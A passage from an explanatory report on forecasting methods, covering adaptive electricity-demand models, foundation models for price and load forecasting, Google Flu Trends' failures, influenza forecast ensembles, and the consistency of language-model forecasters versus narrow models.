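A filter can't tell from one observation whether demand has changed permanently or the day was merely unusual. If each update removes a fixed share g of the error, noise also moves the forecast. When nothing has really changed, the typical forecast error is

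σ × √(2 / (2 − g))

so it rises with g. The table uses noise of 1 GW in its second column and leaves noise out of the other two.

| Share corrected per day | Typical error when habits are stable | Error left five days after a lasting 5 GW fall | Error the day after a one-day 5 GW fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 GW | 3.0 GW | −0.5 GW |
| 50% | 1.15 GW | 0.2 GW | −2.5 GW |
| 90% | 1.35 GW | Almost zero | −4.5 GW |

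The best share depends on how often habits change and how noisy demand is. In the competition that de Vilmarest and Goude won, held later in the pandemic, entrants forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for an undisclosed place with an average demand of 1,100 MW. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), in MW, of four kinds of model from 18 January to 16 February 2021. The autoregressive model uses only past demand.

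| Version | Autoregressive | Linear | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted since January 2020 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Break in March 2020, then Q = 0 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Large Q throughout | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Q and σ² estimated continuously | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

A break followed by Q = 0 had worked well in France during the first months, with errors of 2.79% and 1.59%. In the competition data, ten months after the break, three of the four models did worse with it than with no adaptation. A likely reason is that the break discarded most of what the filter had learned before March 2020, and the filter then gave the lockdown spring as much weight as the latest weeks.

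The large Q was best for three of the four models and almost best for the fourth, so fast adaptation helped more than it hurt in this period. De Vilmarest and Goude note that the large Q wasn't the best choice on earlier data. The last version, VIKING, also estimates how much of the error comes from noise and how much from real change, so the speed of adaptation doesn't have to be fixed in advance. It did nearly as well, though the researchers improved it after the competition. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, a 2023 study of French demand during the 2022 energy crisis, also used VIKING to adjust a GAM.

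People can also adapt too fast. During the competition, the winners kept changing how they combined their models. One day they relied on a single model because it had been the best over the previous week and seemed good on Mondays. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their first method throughout.

The same problem arises when old habits return. Suppose the filter in the example has reached θ = 0.9 and demand goes back to 50 GW. The filter then forecasts 45 GW and takes as many days to undo the correction as it took to learn it, whereas the original model would be right immediately. Neither study tests a full return, but the French data contain a milder example. Including the Saturday model in the combination raised the combination's error slightly in the second period, from 1.44% to 1.49%. Keeping the original model in a weighted combination is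 sensible because its weight can rise again if it starts to forecast well.

People may also return only partly to their old habits. In early 2020, before the pandemic, the competition's GAM had an error 29% lower than the autoregressive model's. A year later, the same GAM without updates had an error 55% higher. Some of this change may be due to the model's ordinary ageing, but it suggests that demand still hadn't returned to its old pattern.

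### Price forecasts and battery trading

Foundation models adapt to change by using the recent history in their input rather than by updating their coefficients. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compared nine such models with two specialised ones on day-ahead prices in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025.

The most accurate models were three versions of TabPFN, a model for tables pretrained entirely on artificial data. For each forecast, TabPFN receives a table of the market's previous 1,449 days, with inputs such as expected demand, wind and solar output and the price of gas. It also receives the next day's inputs and infers the price from the examples in the table. Its forecasts are zero-shot, meaning it isn't retrained on the market's data, but they still use almost four years of that data. The stronger specialised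 model, a small neural network called DDNN, retrains every day on the same number of days.

Lipiecki and Weron also tested whether lower error led to better decisions. They simulated a trader with a 1 megawatt-hour battery who buys in one hour and sells in a later one. The trader chooses the pair of hours with the highest

expected profit = 0.95 × selling price − buying price / 0.95 − €25

where 0.95 is the battery's efficiency in each direction and €25 covers its running costs. Buying at €40 and selling at €120 gives 114 − 42.1 − 25 = €46.9. One strategy trades at any price once the expected profit is positive. Others set limits based on the forecast range. With the strictest limits, the trader buys only below the 75th percentile of the forecast price and sells only above the 25th.

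The table compares DDNN with TabPFN-TS-3, the version of TabPFN adapted to time series. Errors are MAEs in euros per megawatt-hour, and profits are five-year totals in thousands of euros.

| Market | Error: TabPFN | Error: DDNN | Profit without limits: TabPFN | Profit without limits: DDNN | Profit with strictest limits: TabPFN | Profit with strictest limits: DDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.8 | 14.6 | 132.7 | 130.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
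| Poland | 13.3 | 15.0 | 106.1 | 104.1 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| Spain | 11.5 | 12.7 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 42.2 | 46.7 |

TabPFN's error was 9% to 12% lower than DDNN's, but without limits it earned only about 2% more. With the strictest limits, DDNN earned more in all three markets, by 11% in Spain. Every model earned the most without limits, so a trader who cared only about total earnings would choose TabPFN. DDNN suits a trader who will accept a lower total to avoid bad trades.

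A forecast's error can be a poor guide to its profit because the trade depends mainly on which hours are cheap and which are expensive. A model that forecasts every price €20 too high has an MAE of €20, but it picks the same pair of hours as a perfect forecast and understates the profit by only about €2. In Germany, the foundation model Moirai-2 had an error 50% higher than DDNN's but earned 93% as much without limits.

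General-purpose time-series models did worse than TabPFN. Chronos-2 was significantly more accurate than DDNN in Poland but not in Germany or Spain. TimesFM and Moirai-2 had higher errors than DDNN in all three markets. Moirai-2 can't use outside information such as expected wind output, which is a serious disadvantage when wind affects the price.

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) measured how much inputs such as demand, solar output and fuel prices improved forecasts on another set of prices from 2025. Chronos-2 had an MAE of 4.70 with past prices alone and 4.11 with these inputs. The best specialised method, CING-LEAR, fell between the two at 4.20. Averaging its forecasts with those of the better Chronos-2 version reduced the MAE to 3.92. On data from a 2014 forecasting competition, the best foundation model would have ranked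 eighth.

### Demand forecasts for a grid and for single homes

Za'ter and Hodge (2026) report in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* that foundation models need more help with demand. They forecast demand a day ahead in the zones of the Texas grid, training on data from 2017 and testing on part of 2018. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) as a percentage of peak demand for the best zero-shot model and two models trained from scratch. The last column covers zones left out of training.

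| Model | No local training | A fifth of the training data | All the training data | Zones left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7.77% | 5.11% | 2.82% | 3.11% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | – | 6.81% | 3.18% | 3.71% |
| LSTM | – | 9.15% | 3.76% | 6.24% |

TimesFM did best after training on local data, and its lead over the LSTM was largest where data were scarce or the zone was new. Training it only on other Texas zones removed most of its zero-shot error. In Za'ter and Hodge's results, an LSTM trained on all the data beat foundation models trained on a fifth of it for demand, wind and solar power, although they write that the foundation models often did better.

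The zero-shot result probably understates what these models can do. They received at most two days of history, so a forecast for Monday couldn't use data from the previous Monday. The study used older versions of TimesFM and Chronos, which couldn't use weather data. For the models that could, adding weather reduced the demand error by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Za'ter and Hodge discuss how better forecasts could help grid operators but don't simulate any of the operators' decisions.

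Demand in a single home is more erratic, because one person's holiday can change the whole series. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) compares models on two years of daily consumption from one home. SAMFormer, which has fewer than 50,000 parameters and was trained from scratch, had a mean absolute error of 4.28. TimesFM, which has about 500 million parameters, had an error of 4.49 after further training on data from the same home.

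This is weak evidence for small models. Each forecast covered 128 days, and two years contain fewer than six separate periods of that length, including those used for training. The paper also reports that TiReX, another foundation model, had an error of 3.78 at the same forecast length without being trained on the home. This is lower than SAMFormer's error, although the test periods may differ, and Karaouli and colleagues don't discuss it. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) found foundation models about as accurate as transformers trained from scratch on household data. With longer histories as input, some foundation models did better than all of those transformers.

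## Influenza forecasts from web searches and surveillance data

During the French lockdown, the electricity models' inputs, such as temperature, still measured the same things, although people used less power at a given temperature. Inputs that record people's behaviour are less dependable. Google Flu Trends, a public service that ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated the level of flu in the United States from Google searches. It missed the first wave of a pandemic and later gave estimates more than twice the official level.

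Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors and publishes the percentage of visits that were for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These official figures appear one to two weeks late. Google Flu Trends estimated the same percentage within about a day. Forecasters call this a nowcast, an estimate of the present made before the official figure arrives.

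### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common US searches. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week. For each search term on its own, they then fitted the line

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(Q / (1 − Q))

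where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the term's share of all searches, and β₀ and β₁ are the fitted numbers. They fitted it to three-quarters of 128 weeks from 2003 to 2007 and calculated the correlation between the estimates and CDC's figures in the remaining quarter. Doing this for each quarter in each of nine regions gave every term 36 correlations. The term's score was their average, after a standard transformation.

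The researchers then added the highest-scoring terms together and found that the top 45 gave the best estimates. All 45 had some connection with flu, although nobody had selected them for their meaning. Of the next 55 terms, 19 had no connection with flu, and their topics included high school basketball. Accuracy fell steeply once the sum included the 81st term, "oscar nominations". In a final test on 42 weeks from 2007 and 2008, the estimates' correlation with CDC's figures averaged 0.97 across the regions.

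### Why a term that follows winter can pass

High school basketball doesn't cause flu, but both peak in winter. Suppose the figures for one winter are as follows.

| | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for flu-like illness (%) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Basketball searches per million | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The correlation between two series x and y, with means x̄ and ȳ, is

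r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here the mean of the searches is 30 and the mean of the visits is 3. The sum on top is 120, the two sums below are 1,400 and 12, and r is about 0.93. A straight line through the six months gives

visits in % = 0.43 + 0.086 × searches per million

This line would do well every ordinary winter. If a new virus raised visits to 5% in June, when hardly anyone searches for high school basketball, the estimate would be about 0.4%.

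Google's tests could not reliably detect a search term like this. The held-out weeks came from the same winters as the training weeks, all nine regions have winter at the same time, and the final test covered another ordinary flu season. CDC's data also left out the weeks outside the flu season, so the model was not trained on any summers.

A stricter test compares each month with the same month in other years. If flu-like illness accounts for 8% of doctor visits one January instead of the usual 5%, but basketball searches stay at their usual level, those searches provide no information about flu beyond the date. But the training data covered only four winters, so among 50 million candidate search terms, some unrelated ones would probably match even the differences between Januaries by chance.

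### The pandemic wave of spring 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza, widely known as swine flu, reached the United States in spring 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured the size of the outbreak by the excess of flu-like visits over the level expected for the time of year. The excess in Google's national estimates was only 3% of the excess in CDC's figures. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate for the state reached only 1.4%.

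Yet Olson and colleagues also found a national correlation of about 0.95 for the same wave. Correlation doesn't depend on level or scale. If the true figures are 2, 4, 6 and 4% and the estimates are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.2%, the correlation is 1, even though the estimates miss nearly the whole outbreak.

Correlation can also depend heavily on a few weeks. A team from Google and the CDC (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*) reported a correlation of only 0.29 for nearly the same period after leaving out two weeks of intense media attention. One of those weeks appears to have been the week of the national peak.

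Google introduced a revised model in September 2009, with about 160 search terms instead of about 40. The revised model's correlation for the first wave was 0.945, but this isn't a fair test because its training data included that wave. The model was in use for most of the autumn wave. It followed the national figures closely during that time, but its estimate of the total excess was 26% too low. In New York City, its estimates rose and peaked three weeks early.

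Judging by the differences between the two sets of terms, the original model seems to have gone wrong because it relied mostly on searches that track winter respiratory illness in general, which in an ordinary year rises and falls with flu. Complications such as pneumonia accounted for 42% of its search volume, related diseases such as strep throat for 16%, and antibiotics for 12%. Searches containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to match doctor visits, while searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well short.

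This is fairly good evidence that the model was partly detecting winter rather than flu, even without any basketball terms. But Cook and colleagues give other possible reasons. People may search for different words when they fall ill in summer. People with mild symptoms also saw a doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which changed what CDC's figures measured too. The original model would also have underestimated the autumn wave, so the time of year probably wasn't the whole problem.

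### Estimates that were too high

The revised model usually overestimated flu levels instead. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were above CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. Those dates span 107 weekly figures, but the share is about 93% with either total.

This count weights small and large overestimates equally, so the size of the errors also matters. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was about 65% too high. Copeland, Romano and colleagues report in *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the failure, that the estimate for the week of 13 January 2013 was 10.56% of visits, compared with CDC's 4.52%.

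The comparison with a simple forecast is more damaging than the count. The simplest version uses only CDC's figure from two weeks earlier:

visits this week = α + β × visits two weeks ago

A fuller version, which needs only old CDC reports and a spreadsheet, adds the figures from three and four weeks earlier and an adjustment for each week of the year. In weeks outside the data used for fitting, its MAE was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Measured against this baseline, Google Flu Trends had a skill of −0.56.

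Google changed the model again in autumn 2013. Over the next 30 weeks, its error was 0.211, slightly below the fuller simple forecast's 0.233, but Lazer and colleagues found that the difference could easily be due to chance. Its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's.

### Why the estimates rose above the official figures

Copeland and colleagues at Google suggest that news reports about the 2012–13 season caused the error by leading worried but healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that this could happen. Google's system removed sudden jumps in a term's popularity, which usually lasted three to seven days, but it had no protection against a surge that lasted all season.

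Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the errors. The media covered bird flu heavily in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, yet the revised model's estimates for those periods were fairly accurate. Google's chart of news volume seems to begin only in 2010, so it leaves out both episodes. The large percentage errors began in 2011–12, before the surge in coverage that Google blamed.

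"The Parable of Google Flu" identifies changes to Google's search engine as a likely cause of Google Flu Trends' overestimates. In June 2011, Google announced that its results pages now suggested additional searches. In February 2012, it announced that they now listed possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. If 100 people search for "cough" and 20 of them click on a suggested search for flu treatments, the count of searches for flu treatments rises by 20 even though nobody else has fallen ill.

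The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from flu rose and fell with the model's errors, but this evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the full list of search terms, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model used the affected ones. Google could have tested this explanation directly by switching off the suggestions for a random group of users and comparing their searches with everyone else's.

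Both explanations describe a relation shift, because the same share of flu searches now went with fewer doctor visits. Confusing flu with winter explains these errors less well. It explains why a model would miss a spring outbreak, but not why its estimates for one winter were twice the official figures after being close in earlier winters.

Google had also stopped retraining the model after 2009 because it seemed to be working. The table gives averages over the five worst-affected weeks, from 23 December 2012 to 20 January 2013, calculated from Copeland and colleagues' figures.

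| | Average share of visits |
|---|---|
| CDC's figures | 4.8% |
| Model in use | 9.3% |
| Same model, retrained on 2003 to 2012 | 7.2% |
| Elastic net | 5.6% |

Retraining would have removed almost half of the excess. The elastic net gives each search term its own weight and penalises large weights, whereas the old model added the terms together. If one term surges, its effect on the total depends on its weight as well as how common it is. But Google's engineers compared these methods after they knew the outcome of that season. The 2013–14 season was a fairer test, and the improvement that season was smaller than the table suggests.

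### Correcting search data with official figures

Google Flu Trends' errors tended to persist, so if its estimate was too high one week, the next was likely to be too high as well. Lazer and colleagues used this pattern to correct the estimates. If this week's estimate is 6%, and the estimate for two weeks ago turned out to be 2 percentage points too high, a simple correction gives 4%. Their full model combined Google's estimate, the CDC's older figures, Google's errors from two and three weeks earlier, and the week of the year. In 2013–14 its mean absolute error was 0.085, less than half that of either source alone, although 30 weeks were too few to be sure of the improvement at the national level.

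This works much like the Kalman filter for electricity demand. It can adjust to a rise in searches whatever the cause, as long as the cause lasts longer than the delay in the official figures. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar benefit from a model that researchers refitted continually. Adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the model's error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history the model used. Santillana et al. (2014) also let the list of search terms change, with an update each week when the CDC's new figures arrived.

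Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, defend the original service on different grounds. CDC spends weeks revising its figures as late reports come in. Most critics, including Lazer and colleagues, had compared Google's estimates with the final figures, but a forecaster working at the time would have had only the first versions. The table gives the mean squared error of three estimates for the current week, all made before CDC had published anything for it. The first column averages four seasons.

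| Estimate | 2010–11 to 2014–15, without 2012–13 | 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from CDC's first figures | 0.301 | 0.431 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.382 | 5.753 |
| Google Flu Trends, corrected with recent CDC figures | 0.215 | 0.617 |

In the four ordinary seasons, Google's corrected estimates were more accurate than a forecast from official data alone. In 2012–13, when the relationship between searches and flu changed, the correction removed 89% of the error in Google's estimates, but the forecast from official data alone was still more accurate.

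Kandula and Shaman also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's first figures, but their tables don't seem to support this. Over a similar set of seasons, the error was 0.143 for CDC's first figures and 0.215 for the corrected estimates, although CDC's figures arrived about a week later.

Critics mostly judged Google Flu Trends as a replacement for traditional surveillance, although Ginsberg and colleagues had said in 2009 that it was not designed to be one. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 but gave researchers access to search data. Kandula and Shaman report that their own search-based nowcasts had no large errors in the unusually large outbreaks of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

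### Forecasting a turning point

CDC now collects flu forecasts from many teams through a public hub called FluSight, and a similar hub covers COVID-19. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes the task for 2024–25. Each week, teams forecast how many patients hospitals would admit with laboratory-confirmed flu one, two and three weeks ahead in 53 places (the whole country, the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). Each forecast gave 23 percentiles of the possible outcomes. CDC evaluated the 38 models that had submitted enough forecasts. Teams submit each forecast before the outcome occurs, so they can't choose a method after seeing which one happens to fit, as Google's engineers could.

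Epidemics are hardest to forecast when they speed up or change direction. Suppose weekly admissions are 100, 200, 260, 240 and 160. One model, the usual baseline, repeats the latest figure, and another assumes that the latest change will continue. The table gives both models' errors for the last three weeks.

| Actual admissions | Repeat the latest figure | Continue the latest change | Average of the two |
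|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | −60 | +40 | −10 |
| 240 | +20 | +80 | +50 |
| 160 | +80 | +60 | +70 |
| Average size of error | 53 | 60 | 43 |

While admissions are still rising, the two forecasts err in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels most of the error. Just after the peak, both are too high, so averaging can't help much and the baseline alone does better. A model can therefore be more accurate than the baseline over a season but less accurate in the week when hospitals most need to know that the peak has passed.

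The FluSight ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, had similar trouble. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports how often the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome across states and territories. The table gives the share of outcomes within those ranges in the worst week of each season.

| Season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
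|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 29% | 15% |

In the best weeks of both seasons, the ensemble's one-week ranges contained every outcome. The ensemble did worse when admissions were changing quickly, and its one-week coverage was lowest for the week ending 21 November 2022. These extremes are a poor guide to the average week, but they show why a hospital shouldn't rely on a season's average coverage, since the misses cluster. Flu tends to rise in many states at once, so a range that is too low in one state is likely to be too low in its neighbours.

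### Why combined forecasts are steadier

The error of an average forecast is never larger than the average size of the individual models' errors, and it is smaller whenever some models are too high and others too low. A forecaster who picks one model may pick the best, but can't know in advance which that will be. In the example above, each single model was the better one in at least one week.

The hurricane section gave the typical error for an average of two models. For n unbiased models with the same typical error s, and the same correlation ρ between every pair of errors, it becomes

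s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each model's typical error, s, is 100 admissions and the correlation between the models' errors, ρ, is 0.5, the average of two forecasts has a typical error of 87 admissions and the average of thirty has 72. Adding more models could never bring it below 71, because averaging doesn't remove errors the models share. The correlation is likely to be high at a turning point, since every team works from the same recent admissions, so averaging reduces the error least then.

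An ensemble can weight all its members equally or give more weight to those that have recently done well. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compared the two approaches on 30 sets of forecasts from 2023–24, using a score that penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. For national admissions, the best weighted ensemble scored 9% better than the unweighted one. It took a weighted median, with weights based on the previous six weeks. For states and territories, the best weighted ensemble scored 6% better.

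The gains are modest and come from only 23 weeks. The weighting also has to allow for missing models, since the number of national forecasts available each week ranged from 14 to 28. Recent performance could mislead when an epidemic starts to decline, because the models that did best during the rise may then overshoot. During the rise from October to December 2023, however, the weighted median predicted more admissions than the unweighted median and was closer to the actual number.

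## What narrow models give up and gain against models with general knowledge

A traffic model can't account for tomorrow's road closure, and a demand model can't account for a strike, unless someone supplies the news as an input. A language model can combine a written notice of the closure with general knowledge, learned from a vast amount of text, of how closures affect traffic. The usual claim is that a narrow model gives up this knowledge and behaves more predictably in return.

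*Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, a Risk.net comment article written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, argues that breadth of learning is itself a weakness when forecasting financial data. In it, Alexander Denev of the inflation forecaster Turnleaf Analytics says that general models made "very large" errors in his firm's tests compared with its own simpler models. The article gives no figures, and Turnleaf's business is forecasting with those simpler models.

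### What text adds to a forecast

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built 71 forecasting tasks that each pair a series of numbers with a description. They wrote the descriptions by hand so that the numbers alone would not be enough for a good forecast. In one task, the text says that nobody will be able to reach a cash machine on certain days, so withdrawals will fall to zero. In another, the text identifies the series as solar power output, which implies zeros at night, and gives statistics on past output that help a model estimate the peak hour.

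The score builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole range of possible values:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average. Suppose a model without the text gives equal chances to 80 and 120 withdrawals, and the true number is 0. The average distance from the outcome is 100 and the average distance between two draws is 20, so the score is 90. A model that uses the text and forecasts zero scores 0, the best possible score.

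The table gives average scores, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. The last row follows from the finding that text lowered the Llama model's score by 67%.

| Model | Received the text | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, a language model | Yes | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o, a language model | Yes | 0.274 |
| Chronos, a time-series foundation model | No | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | No | 0.475 |
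| Llama 3.1 405B | No | About 0.48 |

The Llama model's advantage therefore came from the text. Without it, the model did worse than the far smaller Chronos and about as well as ARIMA.

The benchmark shows how much text can improve a forecast when the text is known to be relevant. In some tasks, Williams and colleagues changed the numbers to match the text. In tasks where the text concerns only certain days, those days also count for half of the score, however few they are. Suppose the text is a notice that a cash machine will be closed for two days out of ten, and a model's error is 90 on those days and 10 on the others. Its average error is 26, but the benchmark's weighting gives 50. In everyday use, someone also has to find the notice among a lot of irrelevant news.

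The numbers-only models also had no way to receive the news. Chronos-2, a later model, accepts a series that marks each day as open or closed, which was enough for it to forecast the shop closure in the first section. For recurring events that appear on a calendar, such an input takes less computation than a language model and probably works as well.

General knowledge should help most when an event has no precedent in the records. During the French lockdown, for example, a language model could have inferred from the announcement that offices would close and that weekdays would resemble weekends. The size of the fall is much harder to infer. Even figures from Italy's earlier lockdown improved the French forecasts for only a short time.

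### Large failures

In the same tests, GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank than the Llama model but a much worse average score, because a few of its forecasts missed by more than five times the range of the true values. Williams and colleagues capped the score for such a failure at 5. If 49 tasks score 0.1 each and one scores 5, the average is 0.198, nearly double what it would be without the failure. One of GPT-4o's failures was on a task whose text contained scientific notation. Such failures also made the smallest language model's average score worse with the text than without it.

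Narrow models can produce absurd forecasts too. The winter line in the first section predicted negative electricity demand at 36 °C. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, the blogger shakoist, who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, describes adding checks to simple models to catch explosive forecasts. For example, a model that extrapolates growth of 10% a week for a year predicts a 142-fold increase. According to shakoist, part of what foundation models learn from their training data may simply be that ordinary series don't grow explosively.

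The developer of a simple narrow model can work out where it will fail. The equation of the winter line shows that it goes wrong in summer, but nobody could have predicted from GPT-4o's design that scientific notation would cause trouble. This advantage shrinks as narrow models grow. Baste and colleagues, for example, needed careful analysis to find the ceiling in their river model.

### Language models in forecasting tournaments

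On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, people give probabilities for yes/no questions about future events. According to *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), language models generally did worse than human forecasters until 2024, when several studies suggested they could rival the forecasts on such platforms.

Success on questions such as whether a government will fall is only indirect evidence about the forecasts in this report, because answering them depends largely on news and background knowledge. A forecast of tomorrow's demand at 8 am depends mostly on temperature and recent demand, and the Context is Key results suggest that a language model has no advantage when it is given only numbers.

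Comparisons between language models are also hard to interpret, because they depend on when each model's training data end. Paleka and colleagues note that a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one if its data end earlier. On a question about August 2024, a model with data up to April 2024 has about six months more background than one whose data end in October 2023.

### The same answer to the same input

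The claim that narrow models are more consistent combines three properties: giving the same answer to the same input, making forecasts that agree with each other, and keeping forecasts steady when developers retrain the model. Narrow models have a clear advantage only in the first.

A trained narrow model is a fixed calculation, so it returns the same forecast for the same input, apart from rounding, unless its designers built in random sampling. A language model usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones, so its forecast can change from run to run. Paleka and colleagues say that no forecaster's probabilities match perfectly across runs, and that a change from 48% to 50% is no reason to reject a model. They did not measure how large such changes are.

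Averaging removes most of this randomness. If single runs typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points, the average of 25 runs typically differs by 5 / √25 = 1 point, but it takes 25 times as much computation. Williams and colleagues instead used the randomness, requesting 25 forecasts for each task and treating them as a range of possible outcomes.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove. Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-mini each question in two wordings, and the two probabilities differed by more than the study's tolerance in over half of cases. Some of these differences may be random, because each wording had a separate run. A narrow model avoids the problem because it doesn't take questions in words. The closest equivalent is a change of units, which Chronos-2 handled correctly in the traffic audit, where doubling its input exactly doubled its forecasts.

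### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability that an event will happen and a 50% probability that it won't. If we treat these probabilities as prices, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 50 cents. A bettor sells the forecaster one of each for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor hands over $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the probabilities had added up to 90%, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 90 cents and collected $1.

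Paleka and colleagues turned this into a measure of inconsistency. In their version, the price moves as the bettor trades. Moving a probability from p₀ to p earns ln(p / p₀) dollars if the statement proves true and ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) if it proves false. The bettor's best choice here is to move 60% and 50% to about 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, the profit is

ln(0.5505 / 0.60) + ln(0.5505 / 0.50) ≈ 0.01

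If it doesn't happen, the profit is the same, about 1 cent. In general, for a probability a that something happens and b that it doesn't, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This measure penalises contradictions more heavily near 0 and 100%. The sum of 89% and 1% also misses 100% by 10 points, but these probabilities guarantee the bettor nearly 6 cents. Moving from 1% to 11% matters more than moving from 50% to 60% because it makes the event 11 times as likely.

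Paleka and colleagues counted any guaranteed profit of at least 1 cent as a failure, so the example with 60% and 50% is right at the threshold. The table shows the failure rates of o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, on questions from forecasting platforms and on questions generated from news articles.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
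| Two wordings of A have the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

This study used language models from 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so these rates may well be lower today.

Consistency matters to users partly because they can check it at once, whereas they can't yet check the accuracy of a forecast for 2028. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. With all ten of their checks combined, inconsistency correlated with forecast error at 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with forecast error, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may come from some models being better in general. The check on opposites was an unreliable guide to accuracy,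 since its correlation with forecast error was 0.60 on platform questions but −0.36 on news questions.

Making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. When researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts so that related answers agreed, in effect making the bettor's corrections, the forecasts passed the chosen check more often but did not reliably improve on other checks. A forecaster can pass the checks on opposites and rewording perfectly by answering 50% to every question.

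Forecasts from separate narrow models can also be inconsistent. Suppose one model forecasts 30 GW for the north of a country, another 25 GW for the south, and a third 52 GW for the whole. These can't all be right, because the two regions add up to 55 GW. Linear regressions fitted by least squares to the same inputs and dates avoid this problem because they all give past outcomes the same weights, but forecasts from neural networks and decision trees generally don't add up. Even a single system can produce inconsistent forecasts. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for different time steps, so four six-hour steps need not give the same forecast as one 24-hour step. A developer can prevent some inconsistencies, for example by adding the forecasts for the north and south to get the national one.

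### Stability after retraining

Developers regularly retrain many narrow models so they learn from the latest data. Each retraining changes the model's parameters and can shift its forecasts even when little has happened. If a shop's forecast for 20 June rises from 100 to 110 units overnight, the shop may change an order. A common measure of this instability divides the change by the average of the two forecasts, which here gives 10 / 105, or 9.5%.

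In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models that each learn from many series at once. The data were daily series from business and economics, daily sales of Walmart products, and weekly sales by online retailers. Over a one-year test, Zanotti compared retraining schedules that ranged from weekly to never.

Less frequent retraining left the forecasts as stable as before or made them more stable. The improvement was large for three models, including an LSTM that Zanotti ran only on the weekly sales data. Accuracy fell only slightly, with error rising by less than 5% even without any retraining. Forecast ranges were more sensitive to old parameters. Their accuracy often declined as retraining became less frequent, but the loss was usually below 2% at moderate intervals.

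Classical models fitted to one series at a time responded differently to less frequent retraining. Exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, always became more stable but less accurate. A model that learns from thousands of series probably changes less with each new week of data, so it gains less from retraining.

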